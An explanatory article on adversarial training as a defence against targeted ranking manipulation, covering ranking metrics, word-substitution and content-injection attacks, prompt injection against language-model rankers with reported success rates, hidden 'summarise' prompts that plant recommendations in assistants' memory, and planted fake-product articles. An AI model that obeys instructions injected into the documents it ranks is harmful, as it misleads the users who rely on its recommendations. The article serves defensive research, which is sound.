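# Adversarial training as a defence against targeted ranking manipulation

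## Ranking systems and attacks that aim for a chosen position

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers manipulate some examples, pair each with the correct answer and add them to the model's training data, so that the model stops responding to the manipulation. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, but the same idea applies to systems that rank items.

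Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, and an AI assistant asked about coffee machines picks a few products from what it retrieved. Reward models also rank another model's answers by scoring them during its training. When a place near the top is worth money, people have a reason to alter an item to get it there, or to push a competitor's item down.

### From scores to a list

A ranking model takes a query and a candidate item and returns a number, the score, for how well the two match. Sorting the candidates by score gives the list. Suppose a shopper types "quiet coffee machine for a small kitchen" and the shop has five candidates, with these invented scores:

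| Candidate | Score | Rank | Score after D's seller edits D | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| B | 0.84 | 2 | 0.84 | 3 |
| C | 0.62 | 3 | 0.62 | 4 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 0.95 | 1 |
| E | 0.15 | 5 | 0.15 | 5 |

The seller of D has rewritten one product text. A, B and C each drop one place, although their own scores have not changed. Only the gaps between scores matter to the seller. D needed a gain of more than 0.51 to reach first place, and a gain of more than 0.22 would have been enough for third.

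Say that A is the correct answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, so it falls from 1 to 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over N queries:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

Three queries whose correct items stand first, second and fourth have a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Recall@1 is cruder. When each query has a single correct item, it is the share of queries whose correct item comes first, here one in three. For test collections that grade relevance in several steps, researchers often use nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). It divides the grade of each of the top ten items by log₂(position + 1), so that third place counts half as much as first, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the highest sum any ordering could reach, so a perfect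 list scores 1.

All of these measures describe the quality of the list, while the attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. This rate means little without the goal, because lifting D from fourth to second is a failure if the seller wanted first place and a success if the seller wanted the top three. Success rates from two studies therefore often can't be compared.

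### Adversarial examples and the four goals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. D's new text is an adversarial example if the machine is as loud and bulky as before, because the shopper should still prefer the same products but the list has changed. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces a chosen output or moves a chosen item up or down, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error.

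Let f(q, d) be the score of item d for query q, and let S(d) be the set of altered versions of d that the attacker is assumed able to produce, for example by replacing up to 20 words. An attacker who wants first place looks for a version d′ in S(d) with f(q, d′) > f(q, c) for every other candidate c. Without a limit on the changes, a seller could substitute the description of a better product, and it would be hard to say what the item's correct rank should be.

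The attacker can also leave the items alone and alter the query. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, treat attacks on the query and manipulation of documents as separate tests, and the split is easiest to picture in image search, where the query may itself be a photograph. Small changes to pixels can then serve four goals:

- Raise a candidate by altering the candidate. This is the seller's goal: a retouched product photo that comes up for searches it doesn't fit.
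- Lower a candidate by altering the candidate. A rival would want this, though the rival needs some way to touch the picture, for instance a marketplace listing to which several sellers can upload. An owner may want it too, if the picture shows a counterfeit that a brand's investigators are searching for.
- Raise a candidate by altering the query. Here the natural suspect is an intermediary, say a shopping app that forwards the user's photo to a search engine and earns a commission on one brand.
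- Lower a candidate by altering the query. The same intermediary could do this for a client who wants a competitor out of sight.

An altered item stays in the index and is compared with every query, so the alteration has to work for searches the seller can't foresee. Altering a query affects only that search, but it can move items the attacker can't edit.

### Three kinds of altered text

Any edit to a text is visible to someone who looks, unlike a faint change to an image's pixels. Attackers of text rankers have three main options.

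Word substitution replaces words with others of similar meaning, or misspells them, to change the score while the text reads much the same. In a 2021 comparison, Wu and colleagues applied four types of character edits and three types of word edits to queries. Neural ranking models were less robust than older methods in most of the tests, but a few were quite robust to the altered queries.

Content injection adds text to a document, such as an unrelated sentence or the query itself, without changing the existing words. A ranking model that has learned to favour overlap between query and document will tend to score a page higher if the page repeats the query, whatever else it contains.

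Prompt injection is text inside an item that a language model reads as an instruction. It requires a ranker that follows instructions, so it doesn't work on older neural rankers, which only return a number. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two versions. One replaces the ranking task with a different task that the altered passage is certain to win, and the other keeps the task but redefines what counts as relevant. They attribute the weakness to the model's failure to separate a document's content from the instructions around it and to keep using the original criteria when it meets a conflicting instruction.

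The three categories overlap. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) append a short, natural-sounding continuation to a product description. This looks like content injection, but an optimisation procedure chooses the words for their effect on the language model. In the paper's example, the altered product moves from last to first in a list of ten coffee machines. The average effect was smaller. Across three product categories and four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the target's mean position was between 2.4 and 5.3, compared with 5.5 expected by chance.

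### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to each small change in the input, and so which change to try next. Xing and colleagues use this approach. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

Most commercial rankers are black boxes to attackers, and for some years this gave them some protection. Qian and colleagues point out that many earlier attacks on neural rankers needed gradients or parameters, while black-box attacks needed either many trial queries or an expensive stand-in model trained to imitate the target. Prompt injection avoids much of this work because the attacker writes the text once and doesn't have to search for it. Qian and colleagues class their version that redefines relevance as fully black-box, and their version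 that replaces the task as grey-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

White-box attacks also matter for closed systems. Xing and colleagues report that text optimised against one model also transferred to others, so an attacker can develop the text on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

### How far language-model rankers give way

The fullest measurement so far is a reproduction. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, reran the experiments of Qian and colleagues and extended them to more models and more kinds of search. The models include the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families at several sizes, Llama models up to 70 billion parameters, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Flan-T5. The ranking formats are three ways of putting the question to a language model:

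- pairwise, where the model picks the more relevant of two documents;
- setwise, where it picks the best of a small set, here four;
- listwise, where it writes out the whole order.

In the first two formats, a sorting routine builds the list from the model's choices. In all three, the altered document is in the same prompt as the competing documents, so an instruction inside it can also affect how the model treats them.

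The first experiment measured how often the attacks succeeded. The team showed each model a group of documents, put the injected text into one the model had not chosen, and asked again. An attack succeeded if the altered document now came first, and the rate counts only cases in which the model gave a valid answer. In pairwise format, the task-replacing version succeeded against eight models in 90 to 100% of cases on a standard web-search collection. The success rate of the version that redefines relevance varied sharply with model size. In pairwise format, it was 8% for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 98% for Qwen3 with 14 billion, and 100% for GPT-4.1-mini.

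The original study's most surprising claim, that larger models are easier to mislead, mostly held up. A plausible explanation is that larger models are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore. But the trend is not smooth. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was misled in 75% of cases, compared with 3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so applying the trend to assistants in late 2026 is guesswork.

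The second experiment asked what happens to the list as a whole. BM25, a classic formula based on word matches, fetched the candidates, and each language model reordered the top 100 in setwise format. The team then injected text into every document that human judges had marked irrelevant. Mean nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295, a loss of 55%. A selection of the models shows how unevenly the damage fell:

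| Ranker | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, mean over four attack conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.51 | not attacked |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The headline average makes the vulnerable models look slightly better than they are. Yin and colleagues say they exclude the smallest Gemma-3, which could not rank even without an attack, but their mean matches their per-model figures only if that model is included. Without it and the two Flan-T5 models, the other twelve average 0.69 clean and 0.23 under attack. All twelve scored below BM25 alone when attacked, so under these conditions the shop or search engine would have done better without the language model.

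Flan-T5 is the exception, as attacks on its two versions succeeded in about 3% of pairwise and setwise cases and did not lower their ranking quality. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part reads the entire input in both directions before a second part writes the answer, whereas the other models read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suspect that this makes Flan-T5 less prone to favour an instruction that comes late in the prompt. This fits their finding that injected text lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.11 more at the end of a passage than at the start. However, Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in age and training, which might explain the result instead. It also cannot simply replace them, because it failed to produce a valid answer in listwise format with or without an attack.

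The 55% overstates the risk to a shop owner. The attacker in the second experiment knows which candidates are irrelevant and controls all of them, conditions that Yin and colleagues say are often unlikely in practice. A single seller controls one item, so the success rates of the first experiment are a better guide to that risk, though they are still concerning.

### Cases outside the laboratory

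Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in fields that included health and finance. The companies had placed the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend, so that later answers would favour it. Free tools existed for building such buttons. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate, but it reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

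Two AI models recommended the Apollo-9, a smart wristband with "quantum entanglement" sensors that does not exist, after someone published more than ten promotional articles about it. China's state broadcaster used the case in an investigation for its consumer-rights gala in March 2026. Accounts differ on who set it up and how quickly it worked. China Daily reports that the broadcaster's reporters created the product and that the recommendations began within hours. The China Media Project describes a demonstration that an industry insider staged for the reporters, and Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) says the models ranked the wristband highly within days. A researcher has since used the same method with an invented deodorant brand, which ChatGPT recommended over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026).

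Both inventions were demonstrations, with no reported failure rate. They also stretch the definition of an adversarial example, because nobody altered an existing item. The articles about the wristband were new documents, fluent and on topic but false. They contained none of the odd word choices, stray sentences or embedded instructions that a ranking model might have learned to ignore.

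## How training on adversarial examples changes a ranking model

A ranking model can learn to disregard an odd word choice or a stray sentence if its developers show it altered items during training and keep the relevance judgement each item had before the change. One round of this training has four steps:

1. Take a query, a relevant item and an irrelevant item from the training data.
2. Search the permitted changes (the alterations that the developers assume an attacker can make) for the one that does the most harm, here by raising the irrelevant item's score.
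3. Keep the correct label, so that the altered item still counts as irrelevant.
4. Update the model's parameters slightly so that the relevant item gains on the altered one.

The developers alter items across the training set. Each altered item keeps the original's label, so nobody has to judge it again. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare this to a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Copying the label only works if the alteration doesn't change the item's true relevance.

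### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure into one formula. For a classifier, the developers choose parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and S the set of permitted changes. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss largest, and the developer chooses θ to make that largest loss small. Without the maximum, the formula describes ordinary training. The idea of minimising the maximum risk dates back at least to the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald wrote about it.

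A ranker's score is neither right nor wrong until there is a competing score to compare it with, so the ranking form uses pairs. Let d⁺ be an item relevant to query q, d⁻ an irrelevant one, and S(d⁻) the altered versions of d⁻ within the attacker's reach. The developers then minimise

average over (q, d⁺, d⁻) of [ max over d′ in S(d⁻) of ℓ( f(q, d⁺) − f(q, d′) ) ]

where ℓ is large when the relevant item's lead is small or negative. If a rival can also damage the relevant item, the maximum runs over changes to d⁺ as well.

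### A scorer with one trainable weight

A hypothetical scorer with two features illustrates what the training updates do. The score is x₁ + w·x₂, where x₁ measures how well the shop's own product data fit the query and x₂ measures how closely the seller's text matches the query's wording. Sellers write the text, so an attacker can raise x₂ by up to e. Item A is relevant to one query and competes with item B, while item C is relevant to a second query and competes with item D.

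| Item | x₁ | x₂ | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (relevant) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| B, with x₂ raised by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| C (relevant) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| D, with x₂ raised by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

At w = 3 the scorer ranks both unaltered pairs correctly, but B overtakes A, 2.3 to 2.1, when B's seller raises x₂ by 0.2. At w = 1 both A and C stay ahead under attack. The scorer also still ranks the unaltered pairs correctly, so the protection does not reduce clean accuracy here.

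Training can find this weight by itself. Let the loss for a pair be max(0, 0.2 − lead), where the lead is the relevant item's score minus its competitor's. On the unaltered pairs, both leads at w = 3 are well above 0.2, so the loss is zero and ordinary training leaves w unchanged. With B altered, A's lead is −0.2 and the loss is 0.4. This loss grows by 0.2 for each unit of w, so a gradient step of size 1 lowers w by 0.2. After ten steps, w is 1 and both leads under attack are exactly 0.2, so the loss is zero and the updates stop.

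With w = 1, both pairs keep their order against attackers with e below 0.4, but no weight protects both against stronger ones. A's lead over an altered B is 0.4 − e·w, so when e = 1.5, protecting A requires w below 0.267. But C ranks above D because of its text, and its lead over an unaltered D is 0.6w − 0.2, which is positive only if w is above 0.333. Any weight low enough to protect A therefore lets D beat C even without an attack.

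Adversarial training also protects only against manipulation of the feature that the training examples altered. Suppose the score includes a third feature, with weight 1 and value 0 for all four items, and B's seller finds a way to raise B's value to 0.5. Because lowering w did not change the third feature's weight, B now scores 1.2 at w = 1 and outranks A, which scores 1.1.

### The margin rule for linear scorers

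The same arithmetic works for any linear scorer, meaning one whose score is a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Let the attacker move feature j of the irrelevant item by up to eⱼ in either direction. The most harmful change raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, each by the full amount, so feature j adds |wⱼ|·eⱼ to the score. If the margin is the relevant item's score minus the irrelevant item's, then

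worst-case margin = clean margin − (|w₁|·e₁ + |w₂|·e₂ + … + |wₙ|·eₙ)

Features the attacker can't change have eⱼ = 0 and contribute nothing. For A and B, the rule gives 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.2 at w = 3 and 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 at w = 1. If B's seller raises the third feature instead, the result is 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the rule for image classifiers, where each pixel is a feature and every pixel can change by at most the same amount, e. With n pixels of average weight m, the attacker gains e·m·n. This gain grows with the number of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer.

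If the attacker instead has a limit on the total change across all features, the best attack puts all of that change into the feature with the largest weight, and only that weight enters the subtraction. Training against separate limits therefore favours a few large weights with the rest near zero, whereas training against a shared limit favours evenly spread weights. Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, training a linear classifier against bounded worst-case changes is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) builds on this proof to pair such limits with their corresponding penalties.

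Developers may not be able to replace the attacks with weight decay, the standard technique of adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point to a difference in the type of classifier they analysed. The subtraction in adversarial training is inside the loss, so it stops mattering once the model separates the classes by a wide enough margin, but the weight-decay penalty remains. In the invented example, the updates stop at w = 1, where weight decay would keep pulling w down. Goodfellow and colleagues found a large difference in their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with e = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

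### From linear scorers to deep networks

A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, so developers have to search for the harmful change. Researchers took several years to find a search that was both fast and thorough. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first adversarial examples for deep networks and trained networks on them to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. A small network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But each example required its own slow optimisation.

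Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find adversarial examples by treating the network as linear around each input. Their attack calculates the gradient of the loss once, uses it in place of a linear model's weights, and moves every pixel by e in whichever direction raises the loss. Training on such examples cut a network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds an adversarial example in many small steps instead of one and moves the result back inside the permitted set after each step. Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 98.8% on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack. They also found that networks trained on large one-step changes had no resistance to the multi-step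 attack. The earlier figure of 17.9% is therefore probably too favourable, since it comes from the same one-step attack the network was trained on.

Researchers took longer to apply PGD to text rankers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) say they were the first to study PGD for the adversarial robustness of dense retrievers (which compare numerical representations of query and text), rerankers or reward models. A word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can, so their version changes the token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and parts of words.

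Part of the linear analysis also applies to these models. In the invented example, the developers found the worst change to B and then took an ordinary gradient step with B altered. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that such a step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for deep networks. Mądry and colleagues trained them this way anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

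A deep network can avoid the conflict between A and C because it isn't confined to one weight per feature. Suppose the scorer keeps w = 1 but ignores any part of x₂ above 0.8. An attacker with e = 1.5 can now lift B only to 1.0, below A's 1.1. C still beats an unaltered D by 1.2 to 0.9, although an altered D would still win. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shallow linear model can't be constant near its training points and also give different points different outputs, whereas a deep network can represent such a function. Whether training finds that function depends partly on the network's size. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every input the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

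For a linear scorer, the margin rule gives the true worst case, but for a deep network the search gives only the worst change it found. A low loss may therefore mean either that the model resists attack or that the search was weak. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence for the first explanation. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This supports the method for small changes to pixels, but is weak evidence for word substitutions, where the search has to jump from one word to another. Tamber and colleagues warn that text scoring models can look misleadingly robust when the attacker's budget is small.

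Adversarial training also protects deep networks only against changes of the permitted size. The digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those used in training.

### Fixed-set and in-loop training

Developers can collect or generate adversarial examples once, before training begins (fixed-set training), or regenerate them against the current model at each training step (in-loop training). The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) describes adversarial training as adding pre-constructed adversarial samples to the training data, which is the fixed-set form, and calls it one of the most effective defences against specific attacks already seen.

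For the scorer with one trainable weight, fixed-set and in-loop training give the same result, because raising x₂ is the most harmful change at every positive w. The results differ if the attacker can raise either x₂ or another feature, which has weight 2.5, by 0.2. At w = 3, raising x₂ is still the better attack, so a fixed set made at that point contains only that change. After three updates, w is down to 2.4 and raising the other feature does more harm, so in-loop training switches to that attack. Fixed-set training continues to w = 1 and leaves the weight of 2.5 unchanged, so B can still gain 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is more than A's lead of 0.4. An attacker who studies the finished model can look for remaining weaknesses of this kind.

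The advantage of a fixed set is that it takes less computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which means eight gradient calculations per update instead of one. Attacks on text can be slower still. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) saved time by generating altered documents for only a tenth of their training queries. That still meant 100,000 queries with ten documents each, and up to 20 replaced words per document.

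Some methods compromise between the two. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced a random part of it. Tamber and colleagues build an altered version of every text in each training batch, but use only one step to build it. The attacks in their tests are much stronger, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidate texts per step, or up to about 131,000 candidates per attack.

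### Replacing, mixing and penalising

Once developers have the examples, they can use them in three ways. Mądry and colleagues replaced every training input with its altered version. In ranking this can go badly wrong. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, worked with image search models that map queries and candidates to points, so that a candidate closer to the query ranks higher. The usual loss for such a model is

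max( 0, β + distance(q, c⁺) − distance(q, c⁻) )

where c⁺ is a matching image, c⁻ a non-matching one and β the required gap. When Zhou and colleagues carried the replacement method over directly, the models collapsed. The loss itself shows why collapse can pay. If the model puts all images at the same point, both distances are zero and the loss is β, which is less than the loss on any pair whose order the attacker has reversed. When the attacks are too strong for the model to resist, placing everything together is the cheapest answer.

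They solved this by giving the attacker a weaker goal during training. The attack pulls the matching and non-matching images towards each other and stops when they coincide. The loss on a fully successful attack is therefore β, which collapse would not reduce. They compared this with their earlier defence, which trained on images moved as far as possible in any direction. On bird photographs, with no defence, an attack designed to lower the rank of a candidate in the top 1% of results moved it to the 99.6th percentile, almost the bottom. The earlier defence held it to the 79th percentile and the new one to the 5th. Both defences made the models worse at ranking unaltered bird photographs.

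The second option is to mix altered examples with clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, and Tamber and colleagues do the same in their PGD training. Research on recommenders uses a similar sum, called adversarial personalised ranking. In the version given in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020), the worst-case change applies to the model's parameters, and the items stay as they are. Such a model is never trained on altered items, so the method shouldn't count as a defence against sellers' edits without a separate test.

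Developers can also keep the clean loss and add a penalty if an alteration changes the output. The best-known version is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its penalty is the largest difference that a permitted change to the input can cause in the model's output probabilities. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses TRADES for comparison, with the penalty weighted six times as heavily as the clean loss. Developers can use unlabelled documents with this kind of penalty because it compares two outputs of the same model, but on its own it would also preserve the model's existing mistakes.

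Tamber and colleagues train text rankers with a penalty that applies only when an altered text scores higher than its original. The penalty is the square of the difference. If the original scores 0.40, an altered version that scores 0.70 incurs a penalty of 0.09, and one that scores 0.30 incurs none. This suits attacks that promote an item but doesn't address attacks that demote one. When the alteration inserts the query into an irrelevant text, they compare the altered text's score with that of the relevant text instead. They also trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, but left this out of their combined method because it added little robustness.

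Liu and colleagues penalise changes to the order of the whole list. They tested each way of training on BERT, a language model from 2018, with attacks that replaced words by synonyms. An attack counted as successful if it raised the document's rank at all:

| Training | Attack success rate | MRR@10 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.323 |
| Random synonyms added | 63.2% | 0.332 |
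| Adversarial examples added | 55.1% | 0.345 |
| Penalty on changes to the list | 36.1% | 0.373 |

MRR@10 is the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the first ten places. The penalty clearly did best, though the methods differed less in ranking quality than in attack success rate. The ordinary model scored 0.383 without an attack, and attacks with a 92% success rate lowered that by only 0.06. Many of the successful attacks must have moved a document by a few places far down the list. The test attacks were also the same type as those used in training, which favours every method that trained on them.

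### Random augmentation and hard negatives

Developers often add random variations to their training data, such as shifted images or swapped synonyms. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this usually imitates variation expected in normal use, whereas adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally and are used to expose the model's mistakes. Random changes are a poor way to find those mistakes because they raise the score through some features and lower it through others, so most of the effect cancels out. For a linear scorer with 784 equally weighted pixels, the size of an MNIST image, the worst-case change shifts the score about 28 times as much as a typical random change of the same size per pixel.

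Experiments on digits fit this arithmetic. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, although the adversarial changes were on average less than a tenth as large as the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random noise, and these networks still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network with no defence.

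The gap is much narrower in the word-substitution results of Liu and colleagues. Random synonyms alone lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 63%, and adversarial examples lowered it by only eight more points, possibly because a word has few synonyms, so random replacement covers more of what an attacker can do. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the random variations covered every document in the collection and the adversarial examples came from a tenth of the queries. Still, a developer defending against synonym swaps has good reason to try the simpler method, random replacement, first.

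Hard-negative mining resembles adversarial training more closely, because it also trains the model on its current mistakes. A hard negative is an irrelevant item that the model scores highly. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, search the entire corpus for such items with an index that they refresh as the model changes. Szegedy and colleagues made the comparison when they proposed training on adversarial examples. But adversarial training creates new texts instead of selecting existing ones, as mining does.

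In both, training examples can be too hard. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) reports a consensus that the hardest negatives lead to bad training behaviour with the distance-based loss that Zhou and colleagues used. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) likewise cites a finding that "hard but not-too-hard" negatives worked better than the hardest ones.

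Mining hard negatives is no substitute for a defence, however. Liu and colleagues included hard negatives in the ordinary training of all their models, and 92% of attacks on the BERT ranker still succeeded.

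## Targeted and untargeted attacks, and which to train on

Before developers generate adversarial examples for training, they have to decide whether the simulated attacker wants one particular wrong output or any error. There is a short argument that adversarial training should protect best against attackers with a fixed target, whichever goal the developers simulate. The argument holds only under conditions that several well-known defences did not meet.

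### Why a fixed target is harder to hit

If an attacker makes a classifier answer "toaster" to a photo of a beagle, the attacker has also caused an error, but most errors are not "toaster". So if a targeted and an untargeted attacker can make the same changes, know the same things about the model and search perfectly, then

targeted success rate ≤ untargeted success rate

If training ensures that no permitted change can move the model's output farther than some distance r, an attack fails on every input whose output is farther than r from all the outputs the attacker wants. "Toaster", the output the targeted attack wants, is itself a wrong answer, so it is at least as far away as the closest wrong answer, which is enough for an untargeted attack. As training lowers r, the targeted attack therefore fails no later than the untargeted one.

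In the shop with five coffee machines, D needed a gain of more than 0.51 for first place and more than 0.22 for third. If training cuts the largest possible gain from 0.6 to 0.4, D's seller can still get it to third place but not first. To prevent any rise, training has to cut the largest possible gain to 0.22 or less.

The argument gives the order in which attacks fail but doesn't show that training will lower r far enough to stop either of them. The two kinds of attack are equally hard when the target is the closest wrong answer, and they are identical when there are only two possible outputs. The argument also assumes a perfect search, while real attacks on deep networks use approximate ones.

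Perhaps for this last reason, researchers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) cites one paper on each side and reports that targeted attacks were much weaker in experiments on small classifiers. Some of the disagreement may be about what "stronger" means. In one sense, an attack that can produce any chosen error is stronger than one that can only produce some error, even if it succeeds less often.

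### Training on a chosen wrong category

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is a demanding test because many of its categories are similar. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained networks on ImageNet with batches in which half the images had been altered by a single gradient step. An untargeted step raised the loss on the correct label, while a targeted step made a wrong category more probable, either one picked at random or the one the network rated least likely.

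They then tested the networks with the untargeted one-step attack, which could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels:

| Examples used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under untargeted one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Aimed at a random category | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Aimed at the least likely category | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Untargeted | 74.9% | 83.2% |

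Training on targeted examples protected the network against an untargeted attack and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. The higher score from training on untargeted examples, 83.2%, is an artefact, as it exceeds the same network's accuracy on unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. The untargeted step uses the correct label to compute the change to the image, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The targeted step never uses the correct label. Two other one-step methods that don't use it reached only 40% and 55%, so the target itself seems to have helped. Kurakin and colleagues recommend training on targeted examples.

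This protection failed when the attack took many small steps instead of one. For a network trained on attacks aimed at the least likely category, many-step attacks with that same target reduced accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Untargeted many-step attacks reduced it to 23.2%, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary network. Training had not usefully lowered r, so we cannot tell from these results which type of attack fails first.

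The two multi-step results are also consistent with the inequality, even though the targeted attack lowered accuracy far more. Accuracy counts every error, whether or not the network gave the category the attacker was aiming for, so an attacker who wanted any error could have used the targeted search and succeeded in 98.5% of cases. The untargeted search was the weaker procedure, although its goal was easier. A developer who tests a model only with untargeted searches can therefore miss errors that a targeted search would find.

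Targeted attacks were less likely to carry over from one network to another, which is a disadvantage for attackers who can't see the model. Kurakin and colleagues altered images to fool one network and tried them on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. Among images that fooled the first network, the share that also fooled the second was 56% for the untargeted one-step attack, 46% for the untargeted multi-step attack, and 13% for the multi-step attack aimed at the least likely category, even though any error on the second network counted. Multi-step attacks may fit too closely to the parameters of one network, but Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

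### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used targeted attacks for both training and testing on ImageNet because an untargeted attack may only change the model's prediction from one breed of dog to a very similar one, which they did not consider a meaningful failure. Other researchers had recommended targeted attacks for evaluation for the same reason.

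Their method comes close to making the limit r a training goal. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Logit pairing adds a penalty when an image and its altered version get different logits. With z(x) for the logits of image x, z(x′) for those of the altered version and J for the loss of adversarial training on mixed clean and altered images, the developers minimise

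J + λ × average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training only asks that both versions get the right label, whereas the penalty also tells the network that they are versions of the same image.

Kannan and colleagues reported what looked like a large improvement in white-box tests with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The best earlier defence had kept 1.5% accuracy. Their multi-step adversarial training reached 3.9%, and adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%. The attacks they tested against took at most ten steps.

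Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. Their own version of the attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, produced the chosen wrong category in 98.6% of cases and left 0.6% of the images correctly classified. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the 27.9% figure itself was never retested.

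Engstrom and colleagues found the reason for the failure by plotting the loss around individual images. The penalty sometimes made the loss bumpier, so gradient steps took longer to find a harmful change, but the change still existed within the same limit. The title of a follow-up paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), describes this problem.

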